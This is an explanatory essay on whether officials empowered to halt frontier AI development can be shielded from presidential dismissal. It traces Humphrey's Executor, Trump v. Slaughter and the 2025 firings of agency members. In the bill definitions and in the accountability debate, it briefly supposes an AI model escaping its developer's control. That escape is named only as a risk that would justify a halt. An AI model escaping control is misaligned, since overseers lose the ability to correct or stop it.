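# Removal protections and political independence for a body empowered to halt frontier AI

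## The power to halt AI development and the ways officials are shielded from pressure

A halt power is legal authority to order a company to stop training, releasing or running an AI model. The proposals of 2026 would apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the models that companies are training to surpass them. Removal protections, which are much older, are legal limits on when a President or a minister may dismiss an official. Legislatures have combined them with long terms and separate funding to give central banks, competition authorities and nuclear regulators some distance from day-to-day politics, which is what people usually mean by political independence. Removal protection matters here because whoever holds a halt power will face pressure not to use it. In June 2026, however, the US Supreme Court ended most removal protection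 for the kind of official who might hold such a power, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### What a halt order would do

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July with four cosponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are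 lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully is a crime.

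The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heaviest duties fall on companies that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A company at the bottom of that tier spends roughly $9 million a day on AI. A 90-day order against its main model could idle much of $820 million in spending, and a year of renewed orders could idle much of $3.3 billion, not counting lost sales or ground lost to rivals. Larger companies have more at stake. Jamison (2026), in *Why Trump v. Slaughter won’t scare off AI investment*, asks readers to imagine a board considering a single $15 billion investment in data centers for training frontier models.

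A typical regulatory commission writes rules for a whole industry and punishes the firms that break them. An order to halt AI development instead applies to one company, takes effect at once and is based on a forecast of harm. If the forecast is right and the order works, the harm never happens, and the regulator has no accident to point to. The losses from the halt, however, are visible every day. An official who can be fired therefore has good reason to wait for more evidence before ordering a halt.

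The President may also want the opposite result. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower pace of development. President Trump responded on 14 September that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. An official who ordered a halt that month would have been defying the White House. She could not have counted on the companies' support either, because a firm that endorses an industry-wide slowdown may still oppose an order that stops it while its rivals carry on.

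A President could also want a halt that the evidence does not support, for example to punish a company that had offended him. The protection that lets an official keep a justified halt in place also lets her refuse such a request.

### Dismissal, money and empty seats

Dismissal is the most direct form of pressure on officials. Under at-will removal, the President can dismiss an official at any time, for any reason or none. A few dismissals are usually enough, because the officials who remain know they could be next. Career staff can face this pressure too. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, cites Schedule Policy/Career, a February 2026 rule that lets the administration strip firing protections from some 50,000 career civil servants in policy-influencing roles. If the rule survives its court challenge, he argues, an engineer who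 finds a favored company's model unsafe could lose her job for reporting it.

Losing funding is less visible than losing members, but a body that keeps all its members still cannot act if it cannot pay the people who test models. In the United States, Congress votes on most agency budgets each year, and the White House budget office then releases the funds in portions, a step called apportionment that can limit what an agency spends. An AI regulator would be unusually vulnerable to funding limits because it would compete with industry for technical staff. Mukunda contrasts a researcher who could earn $1.5 million in industry with a government post at $150,000, and he reports that the government's existing evaluation body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has lost much of its technical staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to put the factual basis for a halt in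 writing and then defend it at a hearing against the company's own experts, a hard case to win without engineers.

Vacancies can also stop a body from acting, because many bodies with several members need a quorum, a minimum number of members in office or present. If the President sends no nominees, or the Senate declines to confirm them, the body can fall below that number without anyone being dismissed, so no one has an obvious reason to sue. Vacancies are common even on prestigious boards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) lists every period since August 1979 in which the central bank's seven-member board was full, and those periods add up to about 41 percent of the time. For 225 days in 2018, four of the seven seats were empty. A halt body of the same size with a quorum of four could not have issued an order with that many vacancies.

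Whether empty seats help or hurt the companies depends on whether the law lets development continue while the seats are vacant. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, ban artificial superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. A President who left posts empty would prolong that pause. Under the FRONTIER Act, and under any law that lets companies proceed until someone stops them, companies could continue development while the office was empty.

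### The protective devices

A fixed term gives an official a stated number of years in office, but on its own it doesn't stop a President with at-will removal power from dismissing her before it ends. For-cause protection is a statutory rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons. The usual wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes, though the Federal Reserve's statute says only "for cause". The clause is meant to prevent dismissal over policy disagreements, which are not among the permitted reasons.

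Staggered terms end on different dates, so a President cannot fill the whole body at once by waiting for terms to expire. Party-balance rules cap the number of members from any one party, usually at a bare majority. This ensures that at least one member owes the President no party loyalty, although that member can be outvoted. The Federal Reserve has no party-balance rule.

Senate confirmation means that the President's choice takes office only if the Senate approves. The Constitution requires it for principal officers, the senior officials who answer directly to the President, and Congress can extend it to the officials below them. It doesn't stop a President from firing an official, but he gains less from doing so if he cannot install whomever he likes as her successor. The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security, and the Secretary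 could issue or lift a halt without the Under Secretary's agreement.

Quorum rules protect a commission by stopping it from acting when it has too few members. This prevents a President from emptying the commission and running it through one loyal member. But it also lets the Senate disable the commission by withholding confirmations until too few members remain. When the commission's job is to issue halts, that mostly favors the companies. Some statutes, including the one covering Federal Reserve governors, reduce the problem with a holdover clause, which lets members stay past the end of their terms until their successors arrive.

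If a body is funded outside yearly appropriations, for example by fees from the firms it regulates, Congress cannot cut off its income simply by failing to pass a budget. The FRONTIER Act would do this on a small scale by charging large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the public registry on which they must appear. Because only a handful of firms would pay, a long halt might reduce the regulator's income along with the company's. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes a draft bill from Anthropic that raises a similar worry, since AI companies could end up paying the evaluators who judge whether their models warrant a halt.

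An independent commission is a multi-member agency that combines several of these devices. Sunstein (2026) proposes one for AI, with five members and a chair, in *The AI Regulatory Commission*.

### What staggering does

The Federal Reserve says long, staggered terms are meant to insulate its board from day-to-day political pressure. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, with one term expiring on 31 January of each even-numbered year. The current terms expire from 2028 to 2040. A President therefore fills two seats on schedule in a four-year term. A President who took office in January 2029 would fill seats in 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036, and so would need a second term and just over seven years to appoint four of the seven governors.

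The number of seats a President fills is generally the total number of seats multiplied by the President's years in office, divided by the length of a member's term. Term length greatly affects this number, as the table shows for two possible versions of a five-member AI commission.

| Design | Seats that expire in four years | Longest wait to appoint a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seats, 14-year terms | 2 | 8 years |
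| 5 seats, 10-year terms | 2 | 6 years |
| 5 seats, 5-year terms | 4 | 3 years |
| Any size, at-will removal | all | none |

On a five-member body, staggered five-year terms delay a President's control only until the third year. This assumes that no sitting member already agrees with the President, but most Presidents inherit some who do.

Federal Reserve governors often leave before their 14-year terms end, so seats open faster than the staggered schedule implies. Governors who have served since the board's reorganization in 1936 stayed 6.8 years on average, with a median of 5.2. With seven seats, that average means about one departure a year, or four in a presidential term instead of two. President Biden appointed four new governors in four years, and George W. Bush appointed eight in eight. A governor's salary is $183,100. If members of an AI commission could earn several times that at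 the companies they regulate, they might well leave even sooner, and staggered terms would protect the commission less than its statute suggested.

At-will removal makes the schedule irrelevant because the President can dismiss all seven members in a day. Their successors may need Senate confirmation, so the immediate result could be an empty body rather than a friendly one, but an empty body can have the same effect on a halt. If the law limits each order to 90 days and requires a new finding for renewal, as the FRONTIER Act does, an order already in force would lapse because no members remained to renew it.

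### Independence against accountability

The argument for independence is that a halt would immediately hurt a few influential companies and a President who will answer for the economy at the next election, while its benefit, preventing a disaster, may come years later and go to people who never learn of it. An official who can be fired for ordering a halt is likely to share the President's focus on the short term. Economists make a related argument for independent central banks. Sunstein sees a good case in principle for shielding an AI commission from politics, though he grants that there are counterarguments and doubts that Congress still has the constitutional power to do it. Mukunda adds that companies can plan around rules they dislike but not around rules that change with every President. Jamison, by contrast, does not expect the *Slaughter* ruling to deter AI investors. Mukunda also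 cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2008 financial crisis as warnings, but he blames both on industry lobbying. They give only limited support for tenure protection, because protecting regulators from the President does little to stop them from growing close to the firms they oversee.

Opponents reply that such a body would hold enormous power over people who could not vote it out. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that independent agencies came to investigate, judge and fine private parties while the President could not remove their leaders. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR (2026) that a truly independent agency cannot exist because every agency has to belong to one of the three branches of government. The Transformer essay *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* applies the point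 to AI, arguing that elected and accountable institutions should decide how safe is safe enough and which failures should force a halt, because these are political choices. Technical experts can estimate the chance that a model escapes control, but they cannot settle how much economic growth, or how much of a lead over China, a country should give up to lower that chance. Short-lived orders, court review and reports to Congress meet part of this objection, since they limit what an unelected official can do alone. They do not help if the official is too timid or too friendly with the industry, because for-cause protection would also keep her in office while she repeatedly declined to order a halt that the evidence called for.

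## Humphrey's Executor and the independent commission, 1935 to 2024

William Humphrey, the commissioner whose case established for-cause protection, was a reluctant regulator. A former Republican congressman from Washington State, he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. Congress had created it in 1914 to police unfair methods of competition. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch recount his career in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court overruled his case. Humphrey told newspapers that the commission spread socialist propaganda, and he had close ties to lumber interests that it had investigated. President Herbert Hoover renominated him in December 1931 for a term ending in September 1938.

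### Roosevelt's letters

President Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933 and asked Humphrey to resign that July, saying that he wanted people of his own choosing on the commission and was not criticizing Humphrey's work. In August he wrote again, "I do not feel that your mind and my mind go along together". Humphrey refused to resign, and on 7 October Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-sentence letter. The FTC Act allowed dismissal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and Roosevelt alleged none of them.

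Until he died on 14 February 1934, Humphrey insisted that he was still a commissioner. His executor, Samuel Rathbun, then sued for the unpaid salary, about $3,500 at $10,000 a year, in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government. Its judges asked the Supreme Court whether the Act limited the President to the listed causes and, if so, whether the Constitution permitted the limit.

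Roosevelt could have appointed a majority of the Federal Trade Commission, three of its five members, by the autumn of 1935 without dismissing anyone. The first five commissioners had terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, and every later term ran for seven, so seats came open in September of 1933, 1934 and 1935. Dismissing Humphrey gave him that majority about a year earlier. A President who wanted to end a 90-day halt on an AI model would have much less reason to wait.

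### How the Court reached its answer

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* on 27 May 1935. Justice George Sutherland began with the wording of the FTC Act. The government relied on *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), in which the Court had let a President dismiss a customs appraiser for an unlisted reason, although the appraiser's statute contained the same three causes. Sutherland replied that the appraiser's statute set no term of office, so treating its list as complete would have given him the job for life. The FTC Act set seven-year terms, and Congress plainly meant commissioners to serve them out. The ruling gave drafters of later statutes a reason to include a fixed term along with the list of causes.

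The constitutional question was harder because of *Myers v. United States*, decided nine years earlier. President Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, held that law unconstitutional. He reasoned that the President cannot carry out the laws alone, so must be free to choose those who act for him and to dismiss those he can no longer answer for. Applied in full, this reasoning also covered Humphrey, and Gorsuch thinks Roosevelt had good reason to believe he was acting lawfully.

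Sutherland wrote that the Court in *Myers* had decided only that a President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and that Taft's broader remarks did not bind later courts. Because a postmaster does only executive work, the ruling applied only to "purely executive officers." The estate's lawyers also argued that in *Myers* the Senate had claimed a share of the dismissal power, whereas the FTC Act left the decision with the President and restricted only his reasons.

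The government answered that restricting the reasons for removal interferes with the President at least as much. It also argued that officials who enforce new legislation may need "wholehearted sympathy" with its purposes, and that a President should be free to replace a competent official who lacks it. Humphrey, who had attacked his own agency in the press, was a good example. The same argument would come up again with any new AI law.

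Sutherland's reply depended on how he classified the commission's work. Congress had banned "unfair methods of competition" without listing them, so the commissioners filled in the details of the law by deciding which practices counted. Sutherland called that work quasi-legislative. When they charged a company, held a hearing and ruled on the charge, they acted much like judges, and he called that quasi-judicial. They also investigated industries and reported to Congress, and a court could ask them to propose a decree in an antitrust suit. Sutherland allowed that some of this might involve an "executive function", but only in support of the other tasks. He concluded that the commission held no part of the executive power the Constitution gives the President.

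The weakest part of the Humphrey's Executor opinion was its description of the FTC's powers as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Charging a particular company with breaking a federal ban and ordering it to stop is hard to describe as anything except carrying out the law. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that "quasi" was a smooth cover that judges drew over their confusion.

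In the opinion's best-known argument, Sutherland wrote that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will. A commissioner who knows the President can fire him will weigh the President's wishes even if no one is ever fired. But the same is true of a Secretary of Commerce, whom the President may dismiss freely. Sutherland could treat the threat of dismissal as a constitutional wrong only because he had placed the commission outside the executive branch, as an agent of Congress and the courts. On that view, the President was intruding on the other two branches. Later justices who decided that such commissions do exercise executive power saw Congress as the intruder, without having to deny that officials who fear dismissal become cautious.

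The ruling came almost twenty months after the dismissal, long after Roosevelt had filled the seat. Humphrey had died, so his estate could win only money, and the justices did not have to decide whether a court could reinstate a dismissed commissioner.

### The commissions Congress built

The design that the Court approved dated back to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads, with five members, Senate confirmation and the same three causes for dismissal. The FTC Act followed that model. It allowed no more than three of the five commissioners to belong to one party and staggered their terms. A replacement for a commissioner who left early served only the rest of that term, which kept the schedule intact. Five members, staggered terms, a party cap and for-cause protection became the common template.

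Before 1935 Congress did not always limit the dismissal of commissioners. In its brief the government listed six bodies with party caps and overlapping terms but no such limit, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission, both created in 1934. The government took this as proof that Congress thought party caps and overlapping terms were enough. *Myers* may explain some of the omissions, since five of the six statutes came after it, but it cannot explain all of them, because Congress did limit dismissal from the National Mediation Board in 1934.

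After the ruling, Gorsuch writes, Congress created one independent agency after another, and by 1937 a committee that Roosevelt had appointed was complaining of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. Gorsuch thinks the ruling also made Congress more willing to give commissions broad authority, because for-cause protection lowered the risk that a President would gain that authority by replacing the members with people who would do his bidding. He admits that this is unproven, since Congress also gave sweeping powers to departments whose heads the President could always dismiss. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, agrees that independence was central to Congress's intent. By her count, dozens of agencies came to have members whom the President could remove only for cause.

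Custom filled some gaps in the statutes. Presidents and courts generally treated SEC commissioners as protected from removal even though no clause protected them. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court inferred protection for members of the War Claims Commission, which judged compensation claims from Americans imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. The inference was easy because the commission only decided claims. According to Roberts, *Wiener* was the only time the Supreme Court applied *Humphrey's Executor* to another agency. Sotomayor disputes this, saying the justices repeatedly applied and extended the ruling.

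### Four cases that narrowed the ruling

Much of their disagreement concerns *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), a case about the independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated alleged crimes by senior officials and whom the Attorney General could dismiss only for good cause. Prosecution is executive work on almost any definition, so Sutherland's categories could not justify this protection, but the Court upheld it by seven votes to one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked instead whether the protection interfered too much with the President's use of executive power. He found that it did not, partly because the counsel had a narrow job and was an inferior officer, meaning one whom a more senior official supervises. He also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree". *Morrison* thus extended for-cause protection to a new kind of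 official but abandoned the reasoning that had justified it for commissioners.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned two layers of removal protection. The board oversaw the auditors of public companies. Only the SEC could dismiss its members, and only for cause, and the justices assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. This limited the President's ability to hold board members responsible. The Court struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the statute standing, so the board kept its powers. A statute that set up a protected AI testing board inside a protected commission would have had the same problem.

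Ten years later the Supreme Court considered agencies with a single head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had ordered Seila Law, a California law firm, to hand over documents, and the firm replied that the Bureau's structure was unconstitutional. The Bureau's director served a five-year term, and the President could dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), five justices agreed with the firm. Roberts objected that one unelected person could write rules, bring cases and set penalties without answering to anyone elected, and that the Bureau's funding from outside yearly appropriations made this worse. He found only four earlier examples of single heads with such protection, one of which had lasted a year during the Civil War. The Court again removed the protection and kept the agency.

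Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in 2007 an agency modeled on the multi-member Consumer Product Safety Commission, but Congress gave the Bureau a single director. In a part of the *Seila Law* opinion that two other justices joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could still cure the defect by converting the Bureau into a commission. For drafters this was the most encouraging passage in the recent cases. But elsewhere in the opinion, Roberts described the commission protected in 1935 as a politically balanced body of experts with staggered terms, which the 1935 justices had said exercised no executive power at all. Few modern agencies could meet that description. He also called the power to seek heavy penalties from private parties in federal court a quintessentially executive power that the 1935 justices had not considered.

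*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the rule to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court held that it made no difference that the agency regulated a few companies rather than millions of consumers. Removal protection for a single director of a halt body supervising a handful of AI developers would have failed for the same reason. Shareholders also wanted to undo an agreement that sent the two companies' profits to the Treasury, but the Court refused to void it merely because the director had been unlawfully protected. The shareholders had to show that the protection itself had harmed them. Under that approach, an AI company could not escape a halt order simply by proving that the official who signed it was unlawfully protected from removal.

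By 2024 two exceptions to the President's power of dismissal remained. One, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, covered "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power". The other covered inferior officers who had limited duties and made no policy. Lower-court judges disagreed about whether the first exception protected any agency with several members or only agencies that closely resembled the FTC of 1935.

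### What an AI commission could have expected

Someone drafting an AI commission in 2023 would still have had good reason to copy the FTC. *Humphrey's Executor* was binding on lower courts until the Supreme Court overruled it, and *Seila Law* had pointed Congress toward commissions with several members. Presidents had also accepted removal protections for generations. Sotomayor writes that, apart from Humphrey's own dismissal, the government struggled to find any President who had rejected such protections since the late 1800s.

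A commission that only tested models, published its findings and advised Congress would have fitted comfortably within the surviving exception, but it could not have stopped a company from doing anything. Under the 1914 Act, even the FTC had to hold a hearing before ordering a company to stop, and if the company disobeyed, the commissioners had to ask a federal appeals court to enforce the order. A halt that takes effect at once, with fines of millions of dollars a day, goes well beyond that. It applies a federal statute directly to a named company, which is close to what the justices had come to mean by executive power. The speed and fines that would make a halt effective therefore also made the commissioners' removal protection hardest to defend in court.

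If a court had struck down the commissioners' removal protection, the commission would probably have kept its power to halt AI development. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, *Seila Law* and *Collins*, the Court removed the protection and left the agency's authority in place. Congress might therefore have agreed to a strong halt power only because the commissioners would be independent, and then found that the President could dismiss them all and direct how their successors used it. A drafter could have guarded against this with a clause ending the halt power if a court struck down the protection, but that clause would have given every AI company a reason to challenge the protection in court.

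## The dismissals of 2025 and the lawsuits against them

President Trump dismissed protected officials without waiting for the Supreme Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. In January 2025, a week into his second term, he dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which judges disputes between employers and unions. By July 2026 he had dismissed dozens of officials with statutory for-cause protection, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that no President since the 1950s had tried to remove a member of a classic independent commission without a legitimate reason.

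In most of these cases the administration told Congress and the courts that the protections were unconstitutional and that the Supreme Court should overrule or narrow the 1935 decision. It did not accuse the official of misconduct, and it admitted that it had no cause of the kind the statutes required. The judges therefore had few facts to settle and had to decide whether to enforce a precedent that the President expected the Supreme Court to abandon.

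The table lists the main lawsuits and the case of Erika McEntarfer, who was dismissed after an unwelcome jobs report and did not sue. Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025 and tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, that August.

| Official and body | Dismissed | Legal protection | Reason given | Course in court | Position in October 2026 |
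|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Wilcox, National Labor Relations Board | January 2025 | Dismissal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing | None that the statute allows | Won in March and April 2025; Supreme Court stay in May; lost on appeal in December | Out; Supreme Court declined her case on 19 October 2026 |
| Cathy Harris, Merit Systems Protection Board | February 2025 | Dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | None that the statute allows | Same course as Wilcox | Out; Supreme Court declined her case on 30 June 2026 |
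| Hampton Dellinger, Office of Special Counsel | February 2025 | Dismissal only for cause | None that the statute allows | Won a temporary order in February 2025; lost on appeal in March | Out; dropped his case |
| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC | March 2025 | Dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities | Won in July and September 2025; Supreme Court stay in September | Out; lost in the Supreme Court on 29 June 2026 |
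| Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr., Consumer Product Safety Commission | May 2025 | Dismissal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance | None that the statute allows | Won in June 2025; Supreme Court stay in July | Out |
| Shira Perlmutter, Register of Copyrights | May 2025 | Only the Librarian of Congress may dismiss her | None | Lost in the district court; won a temporary order on appeal; Supreme Court refused a stay on 30 June 2026 | In office; appeal pending |
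| Erika McEntarfer, Commissioner of Labor Statistics | August 2025 | Four-year term, no limit on dismissal | Trump's claim that the job figures were rigged | No lawsuit | Out |

### How the cases moved

Dellinger, who ran an office that protects federal whistleblowers, was the first official whose case reached the Supreme Court. A district judge temporarily reinstated him, and on 21 February 2025 the justices avoided ruling on the government's request to remove him at once, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sidesteps Trump firing of watchdog post, for now* (2025). He headed his agency alone, so the *Seila Law* decision on single directors already counted against him. He dropped his case in March, after the appeals court let the dismissal take effect.

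Wilcox and Harris had better cases because each belonged to a board with several members. Harris sat on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who say their agencies unlawfully dismissed or punished them. A district judge reinstated her temporarily on 18 February and gave final judgment for her on 4 March, according to Democracy Docket. Another judge ruled for Wilcox two days later. Both judges relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, then let the dismissals take effect, but the full court reversed the panel by seven votes to four on 7 April, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025). Chief Justice Roberts suspended the reinstatements two days later.

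On 22 May the Supreme Court extended the suspension in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), an unsigned order of about two pages. This stay meant that the lower courts' rulings would have no effect while the case went on. The majority thought the government likely to show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power", but declined to decide whether the surviving exception for expert commissions covered them. Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that the Court normally grants a stay only when it thinks the applicant will probably win. She wrote that the majority had restated the question and then acted as if it had answered it.

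The three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission sued in Maryland, outside the D.C. Circuit. Judge Matthew Maddox ordered their reinstatement on 13 June, and a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, refused to suspend his order, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Lets CPSC Firings Stand*. The Supreme Court suspended the order on 23 July in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025). The justices wrote that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. They said that interim orders do not settle the law, but that lower courts should follow them when similar requests come up.

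This instruction meant that judges had to treat the *Wilcox* order as a guide to who should hold office in the meantime, even though the order had left the main legal question open. The D.C. Circuit had already done so early in July, when it suspended an order that had returned a member of the Federal Labor Relations Authority to her post, because it thought *Wilcox* required this. Kagan described the majority's method as "layering nothing on nothing". Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the stay but wanted the Court to hear a case immediately. He reasoned that lower courts cannot overrule a Supreme Court precedent, so further argument there would only prolong the uncertainty.

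Slaughter's lawsuit was the hardest for the lower courts because she served on the same commission as Humphrey. She won in the district court on 17 July, and on 2 September the D.C. Circuit ordered her reinstatement, finding that the government had no likelihood of success against a precedent about the same agency. Roberts suspended that order on 8 September. On 22 September the full Supreme Court granted a stay without giving reasons and agreed to decide the case before the appeals court had finished. The justices declined to take Wilcox's and Harris's cases early, Good Morning America reported.

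Their cases therefore returned to the appeals court, where a divided panel ruled against both of them on 5 December 2025, while *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally in force. The panel said the 1935 case did not apply because the labor board wields substantial executive power. In January 2026 the full court declined to rehear either case, and in June the Supreme Court's ruling against Slaughter eliminated their remaining argument. The justices turned Harris down the next day. Wilcox made a last attempt, arguing that members of the labor board work like appeals judges and that their protection keeps them neutral between employers and unions. The Court declined her case on 19 October without explanation.

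Lawyers differ on what that refusal means. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026) treats it as making clear that *Slaughter* covers the labor board. National Law Review's *End of the Line* (2026) more accurately notes that a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. Either way, the December ruling stands in Washington, where officials usually bring such suits. It also covers Harris's board, which mostly decides individual cases. If Congress let the Secretary of Commerce order halts on AI development and created a separate panel to review them, the panel's members probably could not count on removal protection in Washington, even though they would only judge disputes.

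### Who is harmed more by a temporary mistake

A lawsuit over a dismissal can take more than a year, and a court has to decide who holds the office in the meantime. That decision may mistakenly keep in place an official whom the President was entitled to dismiss, or keep out one whom he had no right to dismiss. The majority in *Wilcox* considered the first mistake worse. It held that the government would suffer more if a removed officer went on using executive power than a wrongfully removed officer would suffer from being unable to do her job. The majority also wanted to avoid the disruption of officials coming and going. Wilcox and Harris had by then returned to office and left it again several times, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court allows Trump firings from national labor boards* (2025) recounts.

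Kagan thought the majority had weighed the wrong interests on both sides. She wrote that the dismissals mainly harmed Congress and the public, who were supposed to get decisions from a balanced group of specialists whom the White House did not fully control, and that an official's wish to keep her job mattered little. Fourteen presidents had worked under these restrictions since 1935, so she saw no urgent need for the President to dismiss anyone a few months before the Court decided the question. She added that the lower courts had already put both women back, so the stay was a new disruption unless the majority expected them to lose in the end.

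In *Wilcox*, the majority weighed only the President's loss of control against the official's loss of her work. That comparison has some force for an agency whose decisions a later board can reverse. If a labor board member votes on a case and then loses her lawsuit, her successors can overturn the rule she helped to make. A halt on an AI model is harder to correct afterwards, whichever way the court first rules. Suppose a commission votes three to two to stop a training run and the President dismisses one of the three. If a court keeps her out and later finds the dismissal unlawful, the company may already have finished training and released the model, which back pay for the commissioner would not undo. If the court leaves her in place and she loses, the company will have been idle for months because of the vote of someone with no right to the office. A judge following *Wilcox* would not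 weigh these harms.

The Court was more willing to protect a Federal Reserve official, and it let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that an official can ask for the same treatment if she otherwise qualifies for a preliminary injunction. To qualify, she must show, among other things, that her dismissal was probably unlawful, which few commissioners can do after *Slaughter*.

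### Winning in court and staying out of office

Wilcox held a judgment in her favor for 274 days, from 6 March 2025 until she lost on 5 December. She could have worked for at most 34 of those days, and she worked fewer because the appeals panel suspended the judgment for some of them. WBHM's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire members of independent agency boards* notes that she had three years left in her term when the Supreme Court ruled in May, and that Harris had four.

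Slaughter won on 17 July 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 347 days later, on 29 June 2026. She was in office for only a few of those days, including less than a week in September. The members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission did best, with 40 days between Maddox's order and the stay.

These periods are long compared with the 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act. If a commission had to renew such an order by vote, three renewals would have come up during Wilcox's 274 days, and she would have missed at least two of them. A President who wanted to end a single halt would only need to keep the commissioner out past the next renewal vote, even if he later lost the lawsuit over the dismissal.

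### Boards that could not decide cases

Some of the dismissals also left too few members for a quorum. The labor board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. Two seats were already vacant in January 2025, so Wilcox's dismissal left only two members. Regional offices still investigated complaints and ran union elections, but the board could not rule on appeals, except for a few weeks in March when Wilcox was back. The delay favored parties that had lost before an administrative judge. An employer found to have unlawfully fired a union organizer, for example, could appeal to the board and face no enforceable final order while the case waited. The Senate confirmed enough new members to restore the quorum in December 2025, eleven months after the dismissal. The board now has a three-to-one Republican majority.

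The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats and needs two members for a quorum. One member had retired at the end of February 2025, so when Roberts suspended Harris's reinstatement in April, only one remained. The board could not issue final decisions until it regained a quorum in October, while thousands of federal workers were appealing the administration's mass dismissals. National Law Review (2026) describes the case of Toni Savage, who had exposed contract fraud at the Army Corps of Engineers. The board had ruled for her after a decade of delay, but the loss of its quorum then held up her final order. Her supporters wrote the account to argue for a change in the law, but the delay it describes follows from the quorum rule.

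Trump's dismissals in May 2025 reduced the Consumer Product Safety Commission to two Republican members. One of them left that summer, and the commission had no quorum until 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze by 51 votes to 47, according to Product Law Perspective.

The FTC kept working with only Republican commissioners. Trump dismissed both Democrats and left their seats empty, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes. The commission's party cap allowed this because it doesn't oblige a President to appoint anyone from the other party. A President could do the same to an AI commission that needed only three of its five members to act, leaving three members of the President's party free to lift a halt or refuse to impose one.

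### Two dismissals after unwelcome findings

Commissioners can be dismissed for their party or their votes. Two officials lost their posts in 2025 shortly after publishing findings, and their situation is closer to that of someone who tests AI models and reports the results.

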